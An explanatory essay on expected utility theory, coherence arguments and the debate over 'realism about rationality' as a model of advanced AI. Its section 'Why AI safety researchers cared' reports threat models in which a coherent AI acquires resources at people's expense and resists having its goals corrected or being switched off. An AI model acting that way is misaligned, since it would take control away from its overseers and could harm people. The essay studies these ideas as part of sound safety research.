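# Realism about rationality and the coherent ideal agent as a model of AI

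## What is a coherent agent, and why expect advanced AI to be one?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anything that makes choices, should choose given what it believes and wants. The standard version describes an agent whose preferences are consistent enough that an observer can treat all its choices as maximising a single quantity, expected utility. Economists and philosophers developed this theory with people in mind. From the late 2000s, a few researchers who worried about artificial intelligence, including Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, applied it to machines that did not yet exist. They argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would come to behave approximately like the agent in the theory, and drew alarming conclusions from this.

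In 2018 Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, began arguing that this model may reveal little about real systems. He called the mindset behind it "realism about rationality", meaning the belief that a simple, powerful theory can capture reasoning and intelligence. Much of the debate since then has been about which conclusions follow from the theory and which ones people have only read into it.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

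An agent that prefers A to B ranks A as more desirable, or more worth choosing, and an agent that is indifferent ranks the two equally. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) that many economists treat a preference as only a pattern in what someone chooses, while most philosophers treat it as a judgment that explains those choices. The distinction matters for AI because Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about how a machine's behaviour looks from outside.

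Choices seldom lead to one certain result, so the theory deals in lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and in this sense a surgical operation is as much a lottery as a raffle ticket. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To get the expected utility of a lottery, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

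EU = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate this with someone choosing a holiday, who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility depends on what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, she would find exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is three quarters, the lottery has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. An agent that maximises expected utility with these numbers will choose Bangkok over a 70 per cent chance of Cardiff, but will take an 80 per cent chance.

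The end points of the scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, then Bangkok gets 4, and the agent's choices all stay the same. An agent therefore has no absolute amount of utility, and the numbers need not correspond to anything it thinks about.

Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this last point with a hospital administrator in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The administrator, Robert, has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. If no other way of spending the budget would save more lives, an observer can always find a price per life that fits his choices, leaving aside options too large for the money he has left. For example, he might have funded every option that cost less than $500,000 per life and rejected every option that cost more. Robert may never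 have thought of such a price and may find the idea repugnant. If none of his options cost between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, a price of $510,000 describes his choices as well as one of $590,000. The price is part of the observer's description of Robert, and a utility function is likewise part of an observer's description of an agent.

### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions, or axioms, that determine which preferences allow a description of this kind.

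- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. It never finds a pair it cannot compare.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity.* If A is the worst of three outcomes, C the best and B somewhere between, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B. No outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it. Many people think they would accept no risk of death for $10, but as Steele and Stefánsson point out, the same people would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.
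- *Independence.* Suppose the agent likes B at least as much as A. Now mix each of them with the same third lottery C, in the same proportion. The agent must like the mixture containing B at least as much as the mixture containing A. Whatever the two options have in common drops out of the comparison.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. An observer therefore couldn't distinguish an agent that satisfies the axioms from an expected utility maximiser by looking at its preferences. If the agent breaks even one axiom, no utility function fits its preferences.

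In the argument about AI, preferences are coherent if they satisfy these axioms. An ideal agent has coherent preferences and probabilities, and it always maximises expected utility. The theorem does not favour one set of values over another, so both a saint and a murderer can be coherent.

The theorem also doesn't show that anyone should want to satisfy the axioms. People routinely violate independence without seeming foolish, and many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness. The theorem shows that coherent agents maximise expected utility, but concluding that capable agents will be coherent requires a separate reason to think that incoherence puts an agent at a disadvantage.

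### Paying to go in circles

A coherence argument is meant to supply that reason by showing that an agent with incoherent preferences will lose things it values and get nothing in return. The simplest kind goes back at least to the 1950s, and Yudkowsky presents it using pizza as an example.

Suppose someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Her preferences run in a circle, which breaks transitivity. No scores for the three toppings could reproduce them, because each topping would need a higher score than the next, all the way around the circle. Yudkowsky uses a series of trades to argue that this is a practical problem as well as a mathematical one. She is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays one cent to switch to pineapple, which she prefers. Before the slice arrives, someone offers to swap the pineapple for onion for free, and then the onion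 for mushroom. She accepts both times because she prefers each new topping to the last. She ends up with the mushroom slice she started with and one cent less.

In Yudkowsky's version, only the first swap costs anything. If every swap instead costs a cent, and each preference is strong enough for her to pay it, one lap costs three cents. After a hundred laps she has spent three dollars and still has mushroom.

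This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. The argument is appealing because it doesn't assume that any topping is best. Any of the six possible strict rankings of the three toppings would have protected her. Instead, she followed a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Here, the alternative was to keep the mushroom slice and the cent. A reader may object that the cent has only changed hands, so someone else is better off. Yudkowsky answers that the cent can equally stand for the time she spent moving slices around, which nobody gets back.

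There is also a money pump for agents that violate independence, which Yudkowsky adapts from a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s. Offered $1 million for certain or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 50 per cent chance of $1 million or a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, most people take the chance of $5 million. Each choice looks sensible, but no utility function allows both. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of *a* and $5 million a utility of *b*. The first choice requires *a* > 0.9*b*. The second requires 0.45*b* > 0.5*a*, and doubling both sides gives 0.9*b* > *a*, which contradicts the first.

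We can exploit someone with both preferences because the second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss. Suppose a switch is set to A, the certain million, and can be moved to B, the chance of five million. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing, and if it lands tails, he gets whichever gamble the switch selects. Before the toss he faces the second pair, so he pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, he faces the first pair, so he pays another cent to move the switch back to A. He ends up with the same million he would have had if he had left the switch alone, minus two cents. If the coin lands heads, he has lost one cent and gained nothing, so he would have done better to leave the switch alone in either case.

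Beliefs can go wrong in a similar way. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together guarantee it a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone who assigns a probability of 0.51 to both a statement and its negation will pay $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

Yudkowsky describes these examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and acknowledges that they are not theorems themselves. For the real case in favour of expected utility, he points to the complete class theorem, a result by the statistician Abraham Wald that he says he cannot reduce to a simple demonstration. He is confident because many separate results, starting from different ideas of what it means to defeat one's own purposes, arrive at probabilities and utilities, and he thinks no rival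 framework has anything like that support. This convergence should count as some evidence, but how much depends on what each theorem assumes, and much of the later criticism targets those assumptions.

### From pizza to machines

Yudkowsky connects these ideas to AI in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. He starts from the correspondence described above between breaking the axioms and behaving in a dominated way. His example, borrowed from Omohundro, is a traveller with circular preferences among three Californian cities. She pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose and $50 to return to Berkeley. She ends up where she started, $150 poorer, and may be willing to repeat the trip.

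Optimisation is any process that makes a system better at something. Yudkowsky expects strong and general optimisation to remove behaviour like the taxi rides, whichever process does it. The agent or its programmers might notice the waste and change the agent's habits. A training method that rewards good results would tend to reinforce whichever version of the agent kept the $150. These processes can work without using decision theory or targeting irrationality as such, as long as particular cases of incoherence show up as losses.

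Some designers may choose to train for coherence deliberately. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a paper from MIT's economics department, describes a way to train AI models towards satisfying axioms of this sort, both in the probabilities they state and in the choices they make. Nobody has to specify which utility function the model should end up with, but this also means its beliefs and values could be perfectly consistent and terrible, so it still needs other kinds of training. The method is limited evidence for Yudkowsky's step, because it shows that designers can aim for coherence, while he needs coherence to emerge from optimisation for competence in general.

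He then has to deal with the obvious difficulty that no physical machine could be perfectly coherent, because checking every belief and preference against every other would take far too much computation. In his example, A is a mathematical statement and B is a second statement that is a useful step in proving A. An agent asked how likely A is may give a modest figure. If it is then asked how likely it is that A and B are both true, the mention of B may help it see the proof, so that it gives a higher figure. The two answers are incoherent, since A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, but even a very capable agent might give them.

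Yudkowsky considers two ways around this. One is that advanced agents will strictly obey some weaker standard of rationality suited to limited computing power. He finds that plausible, but the standard remains largely undescribed. He would rather base any practical conclusions on the other, which is that humans will not be able to predict any specific, large violation of coherence in advance. If a mistake is simple enough for people to foresee, a capable agent also has enough computing power to find and remove it. If it is big enough for people to care about, it probably harms the agent enough to be worth removing.

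This makes the conclusion a claim about how the agent looks to us, which is why his title includes the word "appear". The machine may have many inconsistencies that no human could find. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky allows that such a machine might even be going in circles because avoiding the circle was too hard to compute, and that human observers would not see that either. Coherence in this sense therefore seems to depend partly on who is watching, and a cleverer observer might catch errors that people would miss.

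Yudkowsky then takes a step that he labels implicit. He infers that because people cannot name a violation in advance, they should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. He knew of no relevant case where this would fail, but it is a larger step than it looks. The safety argument needs a positive hypothesis that the machine will act on a stable utility function, and people's inability to predict its next mistake reflects the limits of their own knowledge.

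The Arbital article also lists ways in which the whole argument could break down, and critics have not always given him credit for them:

- A training process might be strong enough to produce a powerful mind and still overlook some particular kind of incoherence, provided that the mind's own efforts at self-improvement overlooked it too.
- Some incoherence might be harmless to the agent, and then it would not be worth even a little computing power to fix.
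- Someone might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware, and then prevent it from improving itself or creating successors. It could be very capable without having gone through the optimisation that the argument requires.
- There could be some better way of making decisions that violates the axioms and that humans have not discovered yet.

He also thinks it very likely that the argument does not apply to at least some possible designs for a mind. So he advises developers not to let any plan for building AI safely depend on the AI being coherent, unless the plan has other safeguards to fall back on.

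### Why AI safety researchers cared

The argument was attractive because it seemed to require few assumptions. In the 2000s nobody knew how an advanced AI would be built or trained. But if it would look like an expected utility maximiser regardless, one could set the engineering aside and ask what an agent with almost any utility function would do, and two of the answers were worrying.

The first is about resources. Energy, money and raw materials are useful for nearly every purpose, so an agent pursuing nearly any large goal has a reason to acquire them. In a list of claims he put to the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It doesn't hate anyone, but people are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean making fewer.

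The second is resistance to correction. If the developers discover that they gave a system the wrong goal, they will want to change the goal or switch the system off. Either would usually make things worse by the standard of the system's current goal, so the system has a reason to prevent both. Ngo, though a critic of the wider model, accepts something close to this. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he compares an agent with no power to act on its utility function, which loses nothing if the function changes, with an agent that could shape the world perfectly to suit its utility function, which can only lose by a change, as judged by its current function. So the more capable an agent is of getting what it wants, the more it will value keeping its current goals. If that is right, the most capable systems, which people most need to be able to correct,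 have the strongest reason to resist correction.

Both worries are about goal-directedness, the tendency to act in whatever way brings about certain outcomes, across many situations. Coherence is a different property, so the case for alarm needs an argument linking them. AI Impacts' *Agency*, a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, gives one in a single sentence: an agent that has preferences is probably under some pressure to become more coherent, and thus more goal-directed.

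Critics dispute both the argument from coherence theorems and the prediction that advanced AI will be coherent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and later Ngo objected that any behaviour fits some utility function. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* denies that incoherent agents must follow dominated strategies, and *Contra "Strong Coherence"* expresses doubt that deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, will produce strongly coherent agents. Other researchers think the pressure towards coherence is real even if the theorems don't prove it, and Ngo has since moved considerably closer to their view.

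## What is realism about rationality, and is it right?

Yudkowsky's argument about coherent machines assumes that people can say something useful about any sufficiently intelligent agent without knowing how it works inside. Richard Ngo thought many people in AI safety took an assumption of this kind for granted, and in a short online post in September 2018 he named it "realism about rationality". The name is a play on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The post started an argument that ran on and off for more than a year, about both whether the view was right and whether anybody held it. A wiki article on the debate is titled *Something like realism about rationality* because the participants don't agree on exactly what the debate is about.

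### Momentum and fitness

Ngo starts with momentum, evolutionary fitness and intelligence, three properties that people use to describe and predict things. Physicists can write an object's momentum as an equation, its mass multiplied by its velocity. They can prove that two colliding balls have the same total momentum before and after the collision if nothing else pushes on them, without knowing what the balls are made of or who threw them.

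Fitness is roughly how well an organism does at leaving descendants. Biology makes little sense without the idea, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic and harms it in a desert, and how much it helps depends on the rest of the fox and on everything that lives nearby. Ngo doesn't think biologists will eventually find such an equation, because fitness depends on so much that he thinks a full formula would have to describe the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

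Realists about rationality expect intelligence to be more like momentum, but Ngo expected it to be more like fitness. His main reason was that every example of intelligence we have is messy, including human and animal minds and the neural networks that come closest to imitating them. He accepted that humans' ability to handle many tasks evolution never prepared them for counts in favour of realism, because it suggests some general principle at work. But an animal can also thrive in an environment that is new to its species, and we don't conclude from this that fitness has a simple formula.

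Ngo's case is fairly thin, and he presented it that way. He wanted to describe a mindset more than to refute it, and he said he was not claiming that the associated ideas were all false. Given the history of science, he was even optimistic about using mathematics to describe things in general, but he thought intelligent thought was a less promising subject for it than most, while a realist would think it more promising. When a commenter said he had described the view he rejected but not his own, Ngo replied that his was closer to a default scepticism. He thought most things resist formal treatment, so he wanted a reason to think intelligence was an exception.

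Before Ngo wrote the post, Anna Salamon, Stephen Rayhawk and János Kramár had examined the evidence for and against a similar idea, which they called the "intelligibility of intelligence". Ngo had not seen their work at the time.

### What comes naturally to a realist

The post mainly lists nine ideas that Ngo thinks seem natural to people with this mindset. They fall roughly into claims about theory, about AI and about human values.

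The claims about theory begin with the idea that a simple yet powerful framework describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general. Ngo excludes AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and would need infinite computing power to do so. He sees it as a brute-force approach, and leaves it out for the same reason that he wouldn't call physics a simple and powerful description of biology. The other theoretical ideas are:

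- There is an ideal decision theory.
- The study of knowledge rests on Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.
- Given certain evidence, there is an objectively right degree of confidence to have in a claim, even for someone with limited computing power.
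- Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to humans. Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start with the same prior probabilities cannot go on disagreeing once each one's opinion is common knowledge between them.

The last of these is a good example of Ngo's worry, because the theorem is true but may not apply to people. One commenter pointed out that two people who only exchanged degrees of confidence would each have to know exactly what the other might have learned, and work out what each new number implied about it. A single slip would ruin the process. They would do much better to share their evidence.

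The only idea in the list that is directly about AI is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will very likely be an agent. Worries about machines that gather resources and resist correction depend much more on this idea than on any claim about Turing machines.

On values, a realist thinks that some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct, as in mathematics, and that coherent extrapolated volition roughly makes sense. Yudkowsky proposed under that name that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A realist expects such reflection to reach similar conclusions whatever morally arbitrary details it starts from. Ngo also lists the idea that contradictory preferences or beliefs are really bad, even when there is no clear way for them to cause harm. This goes further than the coherence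 arguments, because the people Ngo has in mind would object to circular preferences even in someone very good at avoiding money pumps.

One objection is that the ideas on this list don't belong together. Someone could believe in an ideal decision theory and think morality is a matter of taste, and several commenters accepted some of the ideas while rejecting others. Ngo agreed that the concept was messy, but still suspected that people who find each idea natural do so because of similar intuitions. That may well be true, but if the ideas are linked by intuition, an argument for one lends little support to the rest. A person could accept every theoretical claim on the list and still have no reason to think that AGI will be an agent.

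### "No canonical way to scale me up"

The post grew out of a conversation about ethics. Ngo had told a friend that evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions, so it was fine to accept some contradictions among them. The friend replied that you can't just accept a contradiction, any more than you can adopt as an axiom that 51 (3 × 17) is prime because it feels prime. Ngo thought moral views were more like tastes in food. A person might want her tastes to be consistent but ignore that wish if the tastes were strong enough. The friend answered that Ngo could perhaps overlook his contradictions as he was, but if his brain were made many times larger and he became far more intelligent, a contradiction like that would break his thinking.

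Ngo doubted it, because a much smarter agent might still consist of oddly separate parts, as people do, and describing the agent as having "beliefs" would then leave a lot out. He also thought it plausible that there was "no canonical way" to scale him up.

He seems to have meant that nothing would single out one enlarged version of him as the right one. Consider someone who cares about honesty and kindness and usually manages both. A more intelligent version of her might adopt a rule that puts honesty first. Another might put kindness first, and another might go on deciding case by case. Each could fairly be called the same person with more intelligence, but they could do very different things with a lot of power, so the question of what she would want if she were much smarter has several answers. Coherent extrapolated volition requires roughly one answer, and so does any forecast of how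 an agent would pursue its present goals if it were far more capable.

In everyday life we treat people as consistent agents with beliefs and goals. This is wrong in detail but predicts what they do quite well. Ngo offers two comparisons for extending this model to a much smarter mind. It might be like using Newton's physics in place of relativity, which works well outside unusual conditions. Or it might be like cavemen using their physical intuitions to reason about outer space, where the whole approach is wrong. The model's everyday success fits both comparisons, since the cavemen's intuitions also worked well for throwing rocks.

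Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thought Ngo was asking the wrong question about contradictions. A person whose intuitions require different actions still has to do something, and whatever they choose in effect resolves the contradiction. If there is no fact about which of two outcomes humans prefer, it doesn't matter morally which one a powerful AI aims for. So, she argued, we need to work out human goals only as precisely as they are defined.

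Ngo replied that they may be much less well defined than they seem. Most people's answers to some questions may change with the wording, even when everyone agrees that the questions are very important. Kosoy expected the answers to settle if people had time to consider the different wordings. Even if they didn't, someone who could give a powerful AI any utility function would still have to choose one. This gives anyone designing such a machine a good reason to look for a consistent set of goals. It is weaker as a prediction about minds that nobody designed in this way, since a person who must act can settle the same conflict one way on Monday and another way on Tuesday.

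### Does the case for theory depend on realism?

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what it means for an agent to reason and decide well. The main centre for this research was MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky helped found. Ngo was sceptical of the research, and felt that his scepticism was closely tied to his doubts about realism. The natural reading was that MIRI's researchers did the work because they were realists.

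Abram Demski, one of those researchers, denied this in a later review of the post. He thought Ngo had come close to describing a real view but missed it, and that the post might have made the debate worse by persuading people that they disagreed about this. Demski's position was nearer to "rationality is like fitness". If pressed, he would say that a given organism's fitness function doesn't exist, because each organism has its own environment. But biologists still treat fitness as very important and don't seem to care much about exactly how real it is. He compared the theorists to people urging biologists to invent the theory of evolution to explain the similarities among animals, and their critics to people telling biologists that they didn't need it.

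Ngo found this helpful, and his answer distinguishes two kinds of understanding that his post had conflated. The first is understanding how a thing functions. For fitness, that would involve studying how hearts, nerves and other parts contribute to the fitness of existing organisms. The second is understanding a thing's nature, which means replacing a vague concept with a more precise one. For example, people might once have thought of fitness as the number and quality of an organism's offspring, and biologists later connected it mathematically to gene frequencies in a population.

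Electricity illustrates how understanding what a thing does relates to understanding what it is. Someone who knows how voltage, current and resistance depend on each other can predict what a circuit will do without knowing what electricity is. Once physicists learned that a current is a flow of electrons, they could also explain cases that are puzzling in terms of voltage and resistance alone. Ngo concluded that, in the long run, people need to understand a thing's nature to understand really well how it functions. He had thought MIRI was trying to work out how intelligence functions. He now accepted that it was mainly trying to understand the nature of intelligence, and he found Demski's objection much more reasonable as a result.

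Ngo still had doubts, but they were now about the method of studying the nature of intelligence by analysing mathematically what happens as it increases without limit. He put AIXI, decision theory and much of MIRI's other work in this category. Einstein had done something similar by imagining what happens at ever higher speeds, but Ngo asked whether the method would have worked for evolution. Someone in 1800 might have considered organisms that live arbitrarily long or have arbitrarily many children. Thomas Malthus arguably reasoned a little like this when he considered how populations grow over the long term, but one could also argue that the important insights came from looking closely at actual plants and animals. Even now that we have the theory of evolution, Ngo did not think the extreme cases made sense, and he accepted the concept of fitness but not that of "perfect fitness".

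This was also why he had written about rationality rather than intelligence. We can call one person more intelligent than another without assuming that perfect intelligence exists, but people who talk about rationality usually assume that perfect rationality does. He now proposed separating two claims. The first, that intelligence is intelligible, is about how lawlike the best description of its workings will be. The second, realism about rationality, is about whether intelligence is well defined in the limit, according to the best theory anyone will ever have.

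In 2020 Ngo added a note to the top of the original post, calling this comment a better summary of what he had meant. He wrote that the core disagreement was over how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AGIs whose behaviour worries us. Ngo has since come to endorse something close to the realism he described, but the restated question is still the best result of the exchange. It is narrower than the comparison with momentum, and it applies directly to the ideal agent, which is such a limiting case. A person can think that expected utility theory correctly describes perfect rationality and still doubt that we can learn much from it about the first dangerous machines.

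Demski shared some of Ngo's doubts about the limit of perfect rationality, and he had been working on agents that are only partly goal-directed. But he thought Ngo had misread the research. His example was logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. That work was meant to deal with reasoners that have limited computing power. A perfect reasoner would know every consequence of its beliefs, while a logical inductor starts with inconsistent probabilities and improves them over time. Demski admitted that the method still needs a massive amount of computation, because the researchers had started from ideal rationality and tried to "drag it down to Earth".

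Ngo thought this approach would not get far if the starting point made no sense. Demski answered that the starting point was already useful. People learned to handle gambles by multiplying probabilities by amounts of money, and although this sometimes gives bad advice, the same ideas became a precise tool for statisticians and a looser guide to everyday thinking. Demski's point that an ideal can be worth having even if nobody reaches it seems right, and it is a good defence of studying the ideal. It doesn't settle Ngo's restated question, though, because statistics helps people who choose to use it, while people arguing about AI risk use the ideal to predict what a machine will do.

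### Can a general theory be simpler than its examples?

Kosoy's reply to the post was less conciliatory than Demski's. She thought the broad mindset was mostly correct, and that Ngo was wrong about fitness. Biologists can define fitness as the expected number of descendants of an organism or gene, which is quite precise as long as they can say what counts as a descendant. Momentum is less precise than it seems, because physicists can't define it properly in some of the curved spacetimes that general relativity allows. Scientists successfully apply mathematics to many concepts with fuzzy boundaries, including atoms in physics and demand in economics.

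Ngo answered that one could equally define intelligence as expected performance on a wide range of tasks. That definition would give us a way to measure intelligence, but he had been asking for a model of how it works. His original comparison still holds in this narrower form. Biologists can define fitness exactly but still have no simple way to calculate a fox's fitness from its fur, teeth and temperament.

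But Kosoy had a more general argument about when to expect simple theories. A general theory can be much simpler than a description of any one example, because it can leave out the information needed to pick out that example. We expect a fairly simple account of how planets form continents and which shapes are possible, but not a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among all the continents on all planets. Human brains are like Africa. They are full of evolutionary accidents, but that doesn't tell us whether there is a simple theory of minds in general.

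Kosoy also argued that rationality is in some sense more fundamental than physics, since it tells us how to find the correct theory of physics, and so its theory should be simple too. Ngo replied that mathematics lets us analyse noughts and crosses but is much more complex than the game. His objection seems fair, because a tool doesn't have to be simpler than the things people use it to understand. But Kosoy's point about Africa doesn't depend on this argument, and it is a good answer to anyone who infers from messy brains that no general theory of rationality exists.

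The remaining question was whether such a theory would be useful. Ngo thought a general theory of evolution could show that species adapt faster when they reproduce sexually, but would not help anyone build a better bird. Similarly, a general theory of intelligence might show that agents do better with more computing power, or worse when other agents oppose them, but these conclusions would not make anyone much safer.

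Kosoy thought birds were a confusing example, because Ngo was imagining changes to a complicated thing that already exists. She preferred cars, which engineers build from scratch using mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics. Trial and error would be a poor substitute for these theories, especially for preventing explosions too rare to show up in testing. She also pointed to cryptography, which in the 1960s would have looked like a messy practical field in which theory had little to offer. Cryptographers have since shown that many different protocols are secure if a few well-studied mathematical conjectures are true. They can't prove the conjectures, but they can be far more confident in the protocols than they would be after any amount of tinkering.

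How much theory an engineer needs depends on what might go wrong. Aircraft designers need mechanics if the aircraft might break apart under stress, and chemistry if its fuel might explode. Kosoy traced the danger from AI to Goodhart's curse, the tendency of a strong optimiser to find cases where what it is maximising differs from what its designers wanted. This can happen to any optimiser, on any hardware, so she concluded that dealing with it requires the most general theory.

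This step in Kosoy's reply matters most for the ideal agent. A general theory is simple because it leaves out the details of particular systems. That is harmless if the danger comes from what all optimisers share, but if the danger depends on which goals a system picked up in training, or on how consistently it pursues them, the theory leaves out what we most need to know. Kosoy gives a reason to think the danger is general, but someone has to show that real AI systems optimise hard enough for the theory to apply to them, and the theory's simplicity can't show this.

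Another commenter defended the search for simple rules with a story about astronomy. One group insists that the planets must follow a simple mathematical rule and guesses that they move in circles. A second group says nature is too complicated for that. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors are the ones who find the answer, because the second group has nothing to work on. Ngo accepted this for planets, but asked the commenter to imagine the same two groups studying what makes people happy, or what makes new companies succeed. There the sceptics can make plenty of progress through experiment, while the others may spend years on elegant equations with unrealistic assumptions. He thought the habit of drawing analogies from physics was itself a very good example of realism about rationality.

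### The matrix multiplication argument

One commenter, who had shared Kosoy's outlook until he read Ngo's post, argued that even a computer can need a messy method to solve a clean mathematical problem, so the difficulty is not specific to brains or evolution. His example was multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, which computers do constantly.

To multiply two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns by the method taught in schools, one works out *n*² entries, each of which takes *n* multiplications. That makes *n*³ in total. For two-by-two grids it is eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Call the entries of the first grid *a*₁₁, *a*₁₂ and so on, by row and column, and those of the second *b*₁₁, *b*₁₂ and so on. The top right entry of the answer should be *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂. Strassen gets it by adding two stranger products:

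*a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) + (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂

The unwanted *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. Each of the two products is also useful for another entry, and this kind of sharing saves one multiplication overall. However, the method takes 18 additions and subtractions, while the school method takes four.

The saving grows because the trick also works on blocks. One can cut a large grid into four quarters, treat each quarter as a single number, and then do the same inside each quarter. Each time the grid doubles in width, the school method needs eight times as many multiplications and Strassen's needs seven times as many. For a grid 1,024 wide, the school method needs about 1.07 billion and Strassen's about 282 million. The number for Strassen's method grows roughly as the grid's width to the power 2.81. Later methods brought the exponent down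 to about 2.4 but are far more complicated. The commenter concluded that "algorithms don't get simpler as they get better". He noted that the same seems true of recognising handwriting, where neural networks beat any program that people have coded themselves. If intelligence is like this, the best way to be intelligent may be very complicated, even though the problem is easy to state.

Kosoy answered that the search for faster ways to multiply matrices had two likely outcomes. Mathematicians might find a method that is simple enough to understand and comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible exponent, and prove that no lower exponent is possible. Or there might be an endless series of better methods, each more complicated and harder to find than the last, in which case she expected mathematicians to be able to prove that. Either way, people would understand how hard matrix multiplication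 is, and she expected intelligence to be understandable in the same sense. She added that the simple *n*³ method is good enough for most practical purposes.

She also concluded that if intelligence resembles the endless series, AGI is probably much further away, because evolution searched on an enormous scale that people can't easily match. But in either case, there should be a theory that defines intelligence and predicts how it depends on a program's length and the computing power available to it.

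Both of her endings include a proof that people can find and understand, and we can only hope that one exists. The lowest conceivable exponent for matrix multiplication is two, since a method has to write down *n*² entries. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) described whether anyone could reach two as an open question. Chris Umans, a computer scientist at Caltech who works on the problem, told the magazine that he wanted the exponent to be two "because it's beautiful", and admitted that scientific thinking is hard to tell apart from wishful thinking here. They may be just as hard to tell apart in much of the argument about intelligence, on both sides.

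The commenter replied that machine learning can produce a program that works well but has a very long description and is hard to prove anything about. Kosoy thought this was because the field is young, and noted that people built cannons before Newton and engines before thermodynamics. The commenter thought some things might always be too complicated to prove much about. By this point they were discussing different things. Kosoy had given reasons to expect a theory of the problem that intelligent systems solve, while the commenter doubted there would be a theory of the particular solutions that training finds. She could be right about the problem without resolving his doubts, just as a mathematician who knows the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication still can't tell from it whether a given program for multiplying matrices has a bug.

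### Would the theory help in time?

In a shorter comment on the post, written before his review, Demski rejected realism and explained why he did the research anyway. He said he didn't believe there was a true rationality out there in the world, or a true decision theory, or even a true notion of intelligence. He worked on foundations because he was still confused after accepting all that, and because safety work seemed fairly hopeless to him while people were so confused about the things these words are supposed to describe. He quoted Ngo's optimism about mathematics in support. His case shows that someone could do this research without being a realist, but it doesn't show what his colleagues believed, and his motives have little bearing on whether the research will succeed.

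Rohin Shah, who was sceptical of the research on other grounds, tried to state what someone would have to believe to think it an effective way to reduce AI risk. They would have to believe that people can learn more about the rationality of ideal agents, that this would help them build AI systems they understand better, and that it would happen soon enough to affect real systems. Shah agreed that there was more to learn and somewhat agreed that it would help, but he didn't think it would help in time. The best reason he could find to think it would was realism about rationality, because a theory as clean as physics might quickly lead to large improvements.

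Demski was pessimistic about the timing too. But he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without such a theory, so he worked on the assumption that it would come in time, partly because he thought he could contribute most there. Although the two men had started out arguing about whether rationality is real, much of their disagreement was about how bad the alternatives were.

They did find a more theoretical difference, which Shah explained using software. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the circuits that do the adding. Because each layer is so reliable, people can stack many layers and end up with a search engine, which nobody could explain in terms of circuits alone. Shah argued that only very precise theories support a stack like this. People can use a vaguer theory to reason about things directly related to it, as when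 biologists use natural selection to explain why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but they can't build much on top of the result. He expected any theory of rationality to be this vague, and thought real AI systems were at least two layers above the theories that MIRI studied.

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher who had interned at MIRI, objected that people build on vague theories all the time. Political theories of liberty are much less precise than physics, but they helped people design governments, and management theories seem to help companies. Shah conceded that these might be impressive examples of building one layer on top of an imprecise theory. Filan also pointed out that computers keep working when transistors sometimes fail, because engineers know roughly how often to expect failures and design the higher layers to tolerate them. An imprecise theory might therefore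 be enough if it came with reliable limits on its errors. Shah said he would be surprised to see a theory of rationality with useful limits. As far as he knew, even theories of why deep learning works on new data lacked them, except in special cases far from deep learning's main successes.

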